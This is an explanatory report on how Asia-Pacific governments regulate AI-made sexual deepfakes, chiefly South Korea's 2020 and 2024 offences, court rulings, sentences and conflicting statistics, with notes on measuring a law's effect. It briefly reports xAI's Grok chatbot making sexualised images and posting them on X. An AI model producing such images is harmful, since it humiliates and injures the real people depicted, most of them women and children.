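# Asia-Pacific laws on AI-made sexual images, and what they show about regulating AI outputs

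## What these laws regulate and how their effects can be measured

Synthetic sexual imagery means sexual images or video made or altered with artificial intelligence to show a real, identifiable person who has not consented. Many laws and crime statistics use the broader word deepfake, which covers any realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, video or audio of a real person, including a fabricated speech by a politician. Sexual deepfakes came to public notice in December 2017, when users of an online forum put together dozens of fake nude photos of women celebrities, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

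Since 2020, governments across the Asia-Pacific have tried different ways to stop AI-made sexual images. South Korea punishes the people who make, share and view them. Singapore focuses on getting them offline quickly. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each briefly blocked an AI chatbot. Comparing these efforts requires knowing at which stage each law applies, from an image's creation to its removal, and how to measure whether the law had any effect.

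### Who the images harm

Most of the people in these images are women and girls, though the figures need careful interpretation. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined 2,000 downloadable AI models that users had adapted to depict particular real people, and found that 96% of the models targeted women. Surveys of victims are less lopsided. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, including Australia and South Korea, in mid-2023. In that survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said someone had digitally altered an image without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way.

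That question covered any digital alteration, with or without AI, and people can only report what they know about. The researchers suspect that women less often find out when men share images privately. Women were also 1.69 times as likely as men to report that image abuse in general had harmed their mental health. South Korea did not fit the ten-country pattern, as 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men there had suffered some kind of image abuse.

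The best-known figure for children comes from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), which estimates that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 was affected. The estimate scales up household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, so it also misses children who never found out about the deepfakes.

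Making a synthetic sexual image of someone takes only an ordinary photo, which almost everyone has online, whereas a leak requires an existing intimate picture and a secret recording requires a camera in the room. Caution in private life therefore gives little protection, and Ding and colleagues note that schools in Australia and South Korea have let pupils remove their photos from the yearbook. Cha, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *My Body is Not Your Porn*, trace the history of image-based sexual abuse in South Korea through four periods: intimate images on early computer networks, hidden cameras, extortion rings on messaging apps, and now AI-made images. They argue that the abuse has become increasingly hard for victims to perceive.

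This matters for drafting laws, because an offence of filming someone without consent does not obviously cover a picture of something that never happened, and an offence of sharing images does not cover a man who makes them of a colleague and keeps them. A Dutch woman in the ten-country survey explained why she had not acted on her own case of image abuse: "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't do anything."

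### The tools, and the points where a law can apply

People make these images with hosted chatbots, nudify services or openly downloadable models. A hosted chatbot runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can filter requests, check outputs and block users. A nudify service is a website or app that mainly turns ordinary photos of people into sexual ones. Its owner doesn't want to filter, but does depend on respectable suppliers. In an audit of 85 such websites that Ding and colleagues cite, two large cloud companies provided hosting or content delivery for 62. A downloadable model runs on a private computer, where no company sees the requests. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants built to depict real people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022, all in violation of the hosting sites' terms of service.

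A developer releases an AI model, and a company builds a service on it or a user downloads it. A creator then makes a sexual image, a sharer passes it on, a platform carries it, and a viewer looks at it or saves it.

Model regulation applies at the first step and sets rules on the model's training data, built-in safeguards, testing or release. Service regulation applies at the second step and binds the companies that offer the tool. The wording of such rules determines whom they cover, as two American state laws in Ding and colleagues' comparison show. Tennessee's law covers tools designed for making these images. Arkansas's law lets the attorney general sue the developer of any image generator that has been used to make them, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. A nudify service could fall under both laws, while a general chatbot with weak filters would fall only under Arkansas's.

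Most laws that apply to people who create or handle these images are criminal. Creation offences punish making an image, distribution offences punish sharing it, and consumption offences punish buying, keeping or viewing it. Platforms can receive a removal notice, a regulator's legally binding order to take an image down. All of these are output regulation, meaning rules on what an AI system produces and what people do with it.

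The boundaries between these categories are blurred. A removal notice goes to a company but concerns a particular image, so it counts here as output regulation. A standing duty on the same company to run a complaints system is service regulation, which covers firms that host AI outputs as well as firms that offer the tools. One firm can also have several roles at once, as xAI did when its chatbot Grok made sexualised images and posted them directly in conversations on X. Governments can also put pressure on app stores, search engines, payment processors and web hosts, even though these never handle the image.

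Where a law intervenes determines how much a single act of enforcement can achieve. Taking down one image leaves the creator free to make another. An order against a service affects all its users, but they may go elsewhere. A rule on a model reaches every service built on it, but not copies of the model already on private computers. American states mostly regulate individuals. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly target technology companies. The Asia-Pacific regimes are more mixed. In the table, eSafety is Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator. KCSC is the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content and seeks its removal or blocking.

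| Country | Main approach | Point in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Crimes of making, sharing, keeping and viewing; KCSC review | Creator, sharer, viewer, platform |
| Australia | Court action against people who share; eSafety action against services | Sharer, service, platform |
| Singapore | Fast removal for victims | Platform |
| Japan | Mainly older offences | Mostly the sharer |
| Taiwan | A specific offence | Creator, sharer |
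| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Brief blocks on Grok | Service |
| India | Pressure on the platform that carried Grok's images | Platform |

### What a count of cases measures

Governments usually report results as numbers of police cases. Such a number is the product of three others:

recorded cases = incidents × share reported × share recorded

Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents in a year, victims report 10% of them, and police record 80% of the reports. The official figure is 80. A new law then deters some offenders and gives victims more faith in the police. Incidents fall to 800, reporting doubles to 20%, and police record 90% of the reports. The official figure rises by 80% to 144, even though the number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

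Both shares change in practice. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024), which oversees official figures in Britain, cites police inspectors' estimates that forces in England and Wales properly recorded 80.5% of the crimes people reported in 2014 and 92.4% by 2021-22. That change would raise the count by about 15% with no extra crime. Only 38.8% of the victims in Umbach and colleagues' survey had made any formal report, including requests to a website to take something down. Police forces almost never supply the data needed to separate the two shares, so *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) combines them into one reporting rate.

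The formula also assumes that cases start with a complaint. But police who infiltrate a chat group may find hundreds of victims who did not know they had been targeted, and the counting rules determine whether that is one case or hundreds.

A second product describes what an offender has to fear:

expected punishment = chance of report × chance of identification × chance of sanction × severity

The first three terms together are the certainty of punishment, and the last is its severity. If a crime has a 20% chance of being reported, police then have a 50% chance of identifying the suspect, a court then has a 40% chance of imposing a sentence, and the sentence is ten months, the expected punishment is 0.4 months, or about 12 days. The clearance rate, the share of reported crimes in which police identify a suspect, is 50% in this example, but the offender's chance of being identified is 10%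 because most victims do not report the crime. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) finds in real data that arrest rates for violent crime also fall once unreported offences are counted.

Doubling the clearance rate seems to deter offenders more than doubling the sentence, although both raise the expected punishment equally. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows. Arrest has its own consequences, such as family disapproval and the loss of a job, whatever the court later decides. Lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. In Florida, offending showed no statistically significant drop at 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. This evidence concerns other crimes, mostly offline, so it gives only a starting expectation for synthetic sexual imagery.

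### Before and after, here and elsewhere

Deepfake laws are not randomly assigned to countries, so researchers have to rely on natural experiments, in which events or laws, rather than researchers, determine who is exposed to a change. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland's 2018 minimum price for alcohol. Researchers evaluated the policy by comparing trends in alcohol deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with those in England, which had no such policy.

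An interrupted time series uses one country. The researcher takes the trend before the law, extends it forward, and compares it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, write it as

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·X + b3·T·X

where Y is the outcome, T is time, and X is 0 before the law and 1 after it. The term b0 is the starting level and b1 the existing trend; b2 is the jump when the law arrives and b3 the change in slope afterwards. In their worked example, 59 months of Italian hospital data, admissions for acute heart trouble fell 11% after the 2005 smoking ban. They advise settling the expected shape of the effect before looking at the results. For deepfake laws that is awkward, since a law that works might push police figures up or down.

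Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a country without the law from the change in a country with it. An invented example shows how the result can depend on the method. Country A records 20, 60 and 100 cases in the three years before its law and 150 in the year after. Country B, with no new law, records 120, 160, 200 and 260 over the same four years. A simple before-and-after comparison shows an increase of 50 cases in A. An interrupted time series projects 140 cases from the earlier trend, so the law is associated with 10 extra cases. Difference-in-differences gives 50 minus 60, or 10 fewer cases. In percentages, however, cases rose 50% in A and 30% in B, so the law appears to have raised the growth in cases by 20 percentage points.

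*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) treats this dependence on scale as a basic weakness of the method. The method assumes that both countries would have followed parallel trends without the law, but trends that are parallel in case counts are usually not parallel in percentages. Here the earlier years favour using counts, since both countries were adding 40 cases a year. This is weak support, because, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out, matching trends before a law cannot establish that they would have continued to match without it.

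*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applies a similar design to synthetic sexual imagery. It counts posts on three websites around 28 April 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a ban on publishing intimate images without consent. For each section of a site that carried synthetic sexual imagery, the paper estimates the expected number of posts from a weighted mix of the site's other sexual sections. Posting in the synthetic sections rose above the expected level on all three sites, by about 737 posts a week on one.

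The study attributes this to displacement, in which a harmful activity moves to another tool, platform or country instead of stopping. Counting posts avoids the problem of unreported crime. But one of the largest sites for such images closed a week after the vote, and the study's design cannot separate the effects of the two events. On one of the three websites, the rise had already begun in March, around a British compliance deadline. The data also end in September 2025, before the Act's duty on platforms to remove images within 48 hours began in May 2026. The study therefore tests the effects of an announcement and a closure, and provides little evidence about the removal duty.

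Displacement also biases comparisons between countries. If country A's law drives offenders to country B's platforms, abuse increases in B, and the comparison makes A's law look more effective than it is.

### What else changes when a law arrives

Publicity is the first explanation to consider for a rise in reports, because it can increase the share of victims who report. Levy and Mattsson (2025), in *The Effects of Social Movements*, compared sex crimes with other crimes before and after the #MeToo movement and found that it increased reports of sex crimes by about 10%. The increase was still present when their data ended 15 to 27 months later, and they attribute it to greater willingness to report. Gauthier, in *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, used the delay between an incident and its police report to separate changes in reporting from changes in crime in large American cities.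 Reporting also increased there, though it was already rising before the movement, and the estimates suggest that sex crimes fell.

Governments tend to pass deepfake laws when the issue is already getting public attention. In South Korea, news broke in 2024 of Telegram chat rooms trading sexual deepfakes, and in September some 6,000 women marched in Seoul to demand punishment for those who create, distribute or view them, as Cha and colleagues describe. A rise in Korean cases after that September could be due to the scandal as easily as to the law.

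Police effort usually grows when a new offence is introduced. A special unit or a crackdown raises the share of reports that police record and uncovers cases that no victim had reported. It also makes offenders more likely to be identified, so it may deter people even without a new offence.

Wider legal definitions change what counts as a case. *Sexual offences in England and Wales overview* (2025), from the Office for National Statistics, reported that police-recorded sexual offences rose by 20,435, or 11%, in the year to March 2025. Around 13,000 of these came from two offences that police began recording only in January 2024, one of which was sharing or threatening to share an intimate image. Without those two offences, the rise was 4%. The office's household survey, which changes in the law cannot inflate, found no significant change in the share of people who had suffered sexual assault.

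Better tools increase the actual number of incidents. Hawkins and colleagues found that the creation of models depicting real people sped up after a new downloadable image model came out in August 2024, a month before the Seoul march. A comparison country helps account for this because new tools reach everyone at about the same time, but only if people in both countries adopt them at a similar pace. Counts of AI imagery can also mislead. Some of the hotlines in INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) noted a 2,000% increase on 2023, mostly in animated, computer-generated or stylised pictures, many of which may show no real person.

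Repeated surveys would avoid several of these problems, because researchers ask victims directly and the results do not depend on what police do. Umbach and colleagues surveyed people in Australia and South Korea in mid-2023, before South Korea's 2024 scandal, which provides a baseline for both countries. Asking new samples the same questions would show a trend, though only for the abuse that victims know about.

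## South Korea: criminal penalties for making, sharing, keeping and viewing

South Korea's National Assembly created offences for synthetic sexual imagery in two steps, in 2020 and 2024, each time after a scandal on the messaging app Telegram.

### Two scandals, two laws

In the Nth Room case of 2019 and 2020, men obtained women's and girls' private photos and personal details, blackmailed them into sexual acts on camera, and shared the recordings in numbered Telegram rooms. Users paid to enter, and the higher-numbered rooms held more extreme material. Human Rights Now (2026), a Tokyo-based group that visited Korean police and victim agencies in September 2025, cites totals of about 260,000 users and 1,154 victims.

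The recordings showed real abuse, but the outcry over them also led to the first Korean offence written for deepfakes. Until then, prosecutors could charge only defamation or the distribution of obscene material. Cho and Song reported in *'Deepfake and Realdoll'... Double Standards Amid Similar Concerns* that both were hard to prove. From 25 June 2020, anyone who made or distributed a sexual deepfake faced up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, about $36,000. Distributing one online for profit carried up to seven years in prison.

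The 2020 law did not cover people who made sexual deepfakes for themselves, because prosecutors had to prove intent to distribute. It also did not cover people who kept or viewed them, although five weeks earlier the Assembly had made it a crime to keep or view secretly filmed sexual images. A person could therefore legally keep a deepfake of a woman but not a hidden-camera video of her. In 2022, Jo and Jang's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* described a man who had put his ex-girlfriend's face on another woman's body and spread the videos on Instagram. Police arrested him, but the people who watched the videos had committed no offence.

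The second scandal began in the first half of 2024 with a case centred on Seoul National University. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the wider crisis to 19 August, when cases at several universities came to light. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for Gyeonggi Province's women and family foundation, lists students at Inha University, school pupils and soldiers among the targets. By 6 September the education ministry had counted 617 victims in schools, 588 of them pupils.

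The Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September, 38 days after the first August reports, and the Cabinet approved it on 10 October. It took effect on 16 October 2024, when the government published it in the official gazette. South Korea's Supreme Court, the 대법원 (2026), uses that date to decide which conduct the new offences cover. Public attention to deepfakes then fell quickly, which 백 and 박 attribute to the martial-law crisis that December and the impeachment that followed.

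### The article, clause by clause

The offences are in Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. Its first paragraph applies to anyone who edits, combines or processes a photo, video or recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The amendment raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, the same as for secret filming. It also removed the requirement of an intent to distribute, so making such an image is now an offence even if the maker never shows it to anyone.

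The second paragraph sets the same maximum for distributing, selling, lending or publicly showing such an image. It also applies when the person depicted agreed to the image being made but not to it being shared. The third replaces the old seven-year maximum for distributing images online for profit with a three-year minimum. The fourth, which is new, sets a maximum of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won for buying, keeping, saving or viewing such images. The fifth lets judges increase sentences by up to half for habitual offenders under the first three paragraphs, so someone who habitually makes such images can receive up to ten and a half years.

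Since the 2024 amendment, threatening someone with a sexual deepfake has carried at least one year in prison under a neighbouring article, and at least three if the threat forces the victim to do something.

| Act | Law of June 2020 | Since 16 October 2024 | If the image counts as child sexual exploitation material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or 50m won, with intent to distribute | Up to 7 years or 50m won, whatever the intent | Life, or at least 5 years |
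| Sharing | Up to 5 years or 50m won | Up to 7 years or 50m won | At least 3 years |
| Sharing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years | At least 5 years |
| Buying, keeping or viewing | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30m won | At least 1 year |
| Threatening someone with the image | No specific offence | At least 1 year | At least 3 years |

Without the question of intent, the remaining wording matters more. *성폭력처벌법 제14조의2 허위영상물에 해당하지 않는 딥페이크(Deepfake) 음란물에 대한 형사법적 대응 방안*, a Korean law article, argues that even a minor edit now meets the first part of the definition. Almost everything therefore depends on whether a judge thinks the result could arouse sexual desire or shame. Courts might disagree, for example, on whether a swimsuit photo with an altered body shape meets that test.

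The article is narrow in other respects. It requires someone to have edited an existing photo, video or recording, so 백 and 박 warn that it may not cover an image of a recognisable woman that an AI system generates without such an original. It also does not cover a post that puts a woman's ordinary photo and personal details next to a stranger's sex video so that viewers think the video shows her, because nobody has edited anything. The harm to her can be just as great.

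The article also requires a real person. A court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nude images in a Telegram room, because the evidence did not establish that any of the women existed. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) reports on a bill that would extend the same penalties, including those for viewing, to images of invented people who could pass for real ones. The bill was before a legislative subcommittee in August 2026. Its sponsors argue mainly that it would solve a problem of proof, since prosecutors would no longer need to find a victim. It would also change what the offence protects, because the present article depends on the will of the person depicted, and an invented person has no will.

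None of these offences targets the companies that supply the tools. A separate statute, the AI Basic Act, covers companies that develop and offer AI.

### When the victim is a child

The last column of the table comes from a different law, the Act on the Protection of Children and Youth against Sex Offenses. Making child sexual exploitation material carries at least five years in prison, while making a deepfake of an adult has no minimum sentence and can be punished with only a fine.

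The harsher child law does not automatically apply to a deepfake with a child's face. It covers two categories: material in which a real child appears, and material with a person or depiction that is clearly recognisable as a child. The Constitutional Court upheld the second category in 2015, reasoning that images without a real child can do as much harm as images with one.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court held that a deepfake composite with a real child's face is an image its creator invented, so no real child "appears" in it and the first category never applies (대법원, 2025). The second category may apply if the picture depicts a child in sexual conduct. Judges must look at the picture as a whole, including the figure's apparent age and physical development, the real child's age and identity, where the picture came from and the setting it shows.

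The defendant had put a child's face on an unknown woman's naked body and doctored a second photo of the same child. The judges agreed with the lower court that neither picture was child sexual exploitation material, and let his conviction under the deepfake article stand. Under this ruling, two men who make sexual images of the same 15-year-old can face very different penalties depending on the body and scene they choose, even though that choice does not change the child's humiliation at school.

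### The dispute over viewers

Lawmakers worried mainly that the new viewing offence would punish people who did not know what they were looking at. For this reason, a committee added the word "knowingly" to the fourth paragraph on 25 September 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). A user who opens a file with a misleading name, or whose phone downloads everything in a group chat, commits no offence until they know what the file is.

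In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that people can be punished for knowingly keeping sexual deepfakes they had saved before possession became an offence. The case concerned a man who saved 195 of them between 2019 and 2020, including one of a woman in his university class, and still had them when police seized his phone in December 2024. The appeal court had acquitted him of possession because it saw no proof that he had done anything new with the files after the offence came into force on 16 October 2024. The Supreme Court overturned that decision, holding that possession is a continuing offence and that he was therefore liable for the two months between that date and the seizure, though not for the years before.

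Viewing alone is much harder to prove than possession. A saved file stays on a device and a purchase leaves a payment record, but someone who watches a clip inside a chat room may leave no trace that police can get without the platform's help. The knowledge requirement makes proof harder still, because a viewer can claim he thought the woman was fictional or a willing performer. That defence is weak when the chat room posts the victim's name and school with the picture, but stronger when the material circulates without a label. Most people convicted of viewing will therefore probably have also saved, bought or shared the material.

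Three years is also a long maximum sentence for viewing an AI-made sexual image. 백 and 박 describe the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which sets a maximum of two years for publishing such an image, and a Texas law with a maximum of one year for making one of an adult. A viewer in Korea thus risks a longer sentence than a publisher does under US federal law. However, the Korean clause has no minimum sentence and allows a fine, so a judge can treat someone who viewed one image out of curiosity very differently from someone who kept thousands. The clause leaves that distinction entirely to police, prosecutors and judges.

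Supporters reply that demand drives supply. This argument fits the Nth Room case well, because viewers there paid the men who coerced the victims. It fits the newer cases less well. Human Rights Now describes people who make images of mutual acquaintances and swap them, and a Seoul police investigator, Cho Seung-no, told a forum in August 2026 that many young offenders seemed to treat it as entertainment among friends. These audiences give attention instead of money, but a viewing offence may still help by giving each member of a room a reason to leave. When someone makes images and keeps them to himself, the offence has no audience to deter.

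Consistency may be a better argument for the clause. Korean law already punished viewers of secretly filmed images, and a woman whose colleagues share a sexual video of her suffers much of the same harm if the video is fake. A campaigner interviewed in *用AI伪造色情影像1141份，在韩留学中国博士生获刑1年半* (郝, 2026) said that the humiliation is real even when everyone knows the image is fake.

### Undercover work and the arrest of a police officer

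Foreign platforms answered only about 58% of the data requests Korean police sent them, according to figures in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026). When a platform does not identify an account's owner, one alternative is for an officer to join the chat room.

Korean police have had two covert powers in cases with child victims since September 2021, as Han reported at the time in *Online Grooming Punishment Law Enforced on the 24th*. Officers can hide that they are police while they collect evidence, or go further and work undercover if they suspect a crime. Hiding that they are police normally requires approval from the head of the investigating unit, though since the 2024 reforms officers can obtain it afterwards in urgent cases. Going undercover requires a court's permission. Until the reforms, police could use neither power for a chat room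 that traded only in images of adults. On 14 November 2024, 272 of the 273 Assembly members present voted to extend undercover investigations to adult victims (Daum News, *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted*, 2024). The change took effect in 2025.

Busan police used this power in December 2025, when they obtained court approval to go undercover in a Telegram room where members were allegedly sharing sexual deepfakes. An investigator joined under a concealed identity, followed the room for several months and identified one suspected distributor as a serving traffic officer at Dongdaemun Police Station in Seoul. Police searched his belongings in August 2026 and arrested him on 16 September (Jung, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

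The search warrant cited three deepfake images, but investigators found about 5,600 illegal files on his devices, including some 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material and 1,300 secretly filmed videos. Police allege that he made more than 400 of the deepfakes, which depicted people he knew, between March 2022 and July 2026. He has reportedly confessed.

The allegations fall under both versions of the law. For images he made before 16 October 2024, prosecutors would have to show that he meant to distribute them, while for later images, making them is enough. Possessing deepfakes became a crime only on that date, but under the Supreme Court's ruling the offence also covers older files he still had.

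Jung also describes an earlier investigation of the man for a similar offence, which ended in a suspended indictment, meaning that prosecutors chose not to put him on trial. He joined the police in April 2024. If the allegations are true, he continued after being investigated. Being caught may do little to deter offenders if the consequences are light.

### What sentences courts impose

The longest sentences have gone to organisers. In October 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a 42-year prison sentence for Cho Ju-bin, who ran one of the Telegram rooms in the 2020 scandal, for crimes that included organising a criminal group and making child sexual exploitation material. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced the main defendant in the Seoul National University case to ten years in prison. Such sentences reflect several offences and large numbers of victims, so they are a poor guide to what an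 ordinary maker or sharer would receive.

The best example of an ordinary maker's sentence is that of a 30-year-old doctoral student who made 1,141 sexual deepfakes of seven women from his university laboratory over six months. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, 40 hours of treatment and a five-year ban on working in institutions for children, teenagers or disabled people. The prison term was half what prosecutors had asked for and a seventh of the maximum for a habitual maker. The judge called his conduct particularly serious, but *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues* (Park, 2026) lists several mitigating factors. He admitted everything, showed remorse and had no criminal record, and there was no evidence that he had shared the files. He had also deposited 7 million won with the court for each victim, which the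 women refused to accept.

Before the 2024 amendment, the lack of evidence that he shared the files could have cleared him, but now it only affects the length of his sentence. Both sides have appealed, and at a hearing on 17 November prosecutors again asked for three years. The defence argued that his computer had saved the files automatically and that losing his degree was already a punishment. 郝 reports that the court will rule on 15 December 2026.

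Other recent sentences are somewhat longer, but for more serious conduct. 서울신문's *학교 PC서 교사 사진 빼돌려 딥페이크 제작한 30대 징역 3년* (2026) reports a three-year prison sentence for a computer contractor who copied about 220,000 photos and videos of staff at 19 schools, made deepfakes from some of them, and kept child sexual exploitation material.

The Daegu High Court sentenced a man to two years and six months in prison for making and selling deepfakes of two singers in the group aespa, according to a statement by their agency (reproduced in MLim, 2026, *Court Rules Prison Sentence For Creator Of Deepfake Content Targeting aespa*). The sentence is below the new three-year minimum for selling deepfakes online, so either he committed the crime before October 2024 or the judges used their power to go below a statutory minimum.

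Judges' power to reduce minimum sentences weakens those minimums considerably. Korean courts can suspend a prison sentence of up to three years, so the minimum for selling deepfakes doesn't guarantee prison even without a reduction. The five-year minimum for making child sexual exploitation material is too long to suspend, but a judge can halve it to two and a half years and then suspend the sentence. 이데일리's *N번방 후 성착취물 제작 재판 9배↑…법원 처벌은 ‘솜방망이’* (2026) reports that judges often do this. The number of defendants on trial for making such material has risen almost tenfold since the Nth Room case, while the share who go to prison has fallen.

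The Supreme Court's sentencing guidelines leave room for this. The version that took effect in January 2021 (대법원, *디지털 성범죄 양형기준*, 2021) sets a normal range of five to nine years for making child sexual exploitation material, or two and a half to six years with mitigating factors. The normal range for buying or keeping such material is ten months to two years, and a judge can suspend any sentence in that range.

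The share of offenders jailed can fall without judges becoming more lenient, because police who pursue more cases will bring in more minor offenders. The number of people in prison may even rise. If trials increase tenfold and the share jailed halves, five times as many people go to prison. These figures are good evidence of how judges handle a high minimum sentence. They are only indirect evidence of how many deepfake offenders avoid prison, because they cover all kinds of child sexual exploitation material.

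### Offenders under 19

Most of the suspects exposed in the 2024 scandal were too young to be sentenced as adults. According to police figures cited by Human Rights Now, teenagers made up 80% of deepfake suspects in 2024 and 60% in the first half of 2025.

Children under 14 have no criminal liability in South Korea, but from the age of ten a juvenile court can order protective measures for them. These range from supervision by a guardian to a reformatory stay of up to two years for older children. The authorities may send offenders aged 14 to 18 to the same juvenile court, whose measures leave no criminal record, or prosecute them in an ordinary criminal court. The criminal court usually sets a minimum and a maximum term, and the release date depends on the offender's progress. The sentencing guidelines apply only to defendants aged 19 and over.

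Some teenagers do go to prison. In September 2026 a court in Incheon jailed one who had put the faces of five teachers on nude photos and distributed them. *교사 5명 얼굴로 불법 합성물 만든 10대 징역형 법정구속* (김, 2026) gives the longer term of the sentence as two years. The court considered the offence especially grave because the posts revealed the teachers' real names, school and contact details, according to 서울신문's *교사 5명 얼굴 나체사진에 합성하고 유포한 10대…법정 구속* (2026). Two years is far below the seven-year maximum. Raising that maximum from five years is unlikely to have changed much for a 15-year-old, who would probably have gone to juvenile court under either version.

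Whether teenagers know they are committing a crime is disputed. When the Cabinet approved the amendment, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said that many offenders were minors who did not realise how serious their actions were, according to Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession*. Cho, the police investigator, said the same of young suspects two years later. 백 and 박 disagree, citing a late-2024 education ministry survey as evidence that teenagers know these images are criminal and harmful.

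Neither source is neutral, since a suspect benefits from claiming ignorance and a pupil filling in a school questionnaire knows which answer is expected. But if the survey is closer to the truth, lessons that only explain the law will achieve little. When asked what would prevent the abuse, 85.5% of the pupils chose education and 79.8% chose quick and certain punishment.

Certainty of punishment also depends on whether victims, who are often classmates of the offender, report the crime. Police rules require officers to keep the parents of a victim under 19 informed about the investigation. Kim writes that some children give up on reporting once they learn this, because they do not want their parents to know the images exist.

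## South Korea: what police, regulator and victim-centre figures show

Police figures leave out children who stay silent so that their parents won't find out, but other counts may include them. The KCSC counts the items it wants platforms to remove or block, police count reported crimes and suspects, and a national victim support centre counts the people it helps. In 2025 the KCSC's count fell by almost a third, while the police and victim-centre counts rose. In 2026 the KCSC's count rose, while police said deepfake offences were falling.

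### Three counts of different things

| Year | KCSC: items | Police: reported cases | Victim centre: synthesis and editing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 156 | |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 160 | |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 180 | |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 964 (to 25 October) | 1,384 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,553 (November 2024 to October 2025) | 1,616 |
| 2026 | 17,378 (January to August) | "Falling", no number given | |

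The first column comes from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026), which describes it as videos sent to the regulator for review. Up to 2024, the figures are within two items of the KCSC's correction request totals, as reproduced by 백 and 박. A correction request asks a site to delete material or an internet provider to block it, so in practice the series measures how often the regulator acted.

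The KCSC handled an average of 2,172 items a month in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 26,000, above the 2024 peak. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, 2026) reports that the KCSC had made 19,197 requests by October. If that covers ten full months, the full-year estimate falls to about 23,000, roughly level with 2024.

An item in the KCSC's count is a post or a video, and one person can produce hundreds. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, describes a 15-year-old who made and distributed 590 deepfake videos of female celebrities through three Telegram channels. He is one suspect in the police figures, but his videos could add hundreds of items to that count, and more if other people repost them.

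The maker may also be outside South Korea. 백 and 박 cite a 2023 study by Security Hero, an American company, which found that 53% of the people shown in deepfake pornography were Korean. Korean criminal law does little to deter someone in another country from making fake videos of a Korean singer, but those videos can still reach the KCSC. Its count is therefore a reasonable guide to how much material the authorities find, but a poor guide to how many people in South Korea are making it.

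백 and 박 calculate that police reports rose 435.6% from 2023 to 2024, but their 2024 figure of 964 runs only to 25 October, so they are comparing less than ten months with a full year. They also list recorded offences, a second police series that also covers threats to distribute images, with 259 in 2021, 170 in 2022, 168 in 2023 and 550 in 2024. Recorded offences outnumbered reports in 2021 but were much lower in 2024, so the size of the rise depends on which series is used.

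Neither police series can be used to measure the effect of the 2020 law that first made sexual deepfakes a specific offence, because both start in 2021. Reports to police rose only slightly each year from 2021 to 2023, while the KCSC's count almost quadrupled. Material was spreading quickly under a law that already carried up to five years in prison, and very few victims were going to the police.

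The victim centre's figures look the most worrying for 2025, but they count everyone the centre helped that year, including people who first came to it earlier. The Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes* reports that synthesis and editing cases rose 16.8%, while secret filming cases fell 7.8%. Women accounted for 1,581 of the synthesis cases and men for 35. 김 and 안 report that 745 of the 1,616 synthesis cases were new victims and 871 were people the centre was already supporting.

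More than 54% of the 1,384 cases in 2024 were probably new, given how many victims that year's scandal brought to light. If so, fewer people came forward for the first time in 2025. Across all kinds of digital sex crime, the centre's new victims fell by 10.3% while continuing victims rose by 26.3%. The 16.8% rise may therefore mostly reflect how long the harm lasts, because the centre keeps looking for copies after the first removal.

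백 and 박 also quote a different 2024 total, 1,807 victims, from the institute that runs the centre. The 2025 figure would be 11% lower than that. The 16.8% comparison is safer because both numbers come from the same published series, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on a change of this size.

### Reports before and after the 2024 amendment

The amended law took effect on 16 October 2024. Police released running totals of deepfake reports several times that autumn, and the differences between them give a rough daily series. There were 812 reports by 25 September (The Korea Times, *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers*), 921 by 14 October (The Korea Herald) and 964 by 25 October (The Korea Times, *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year*).

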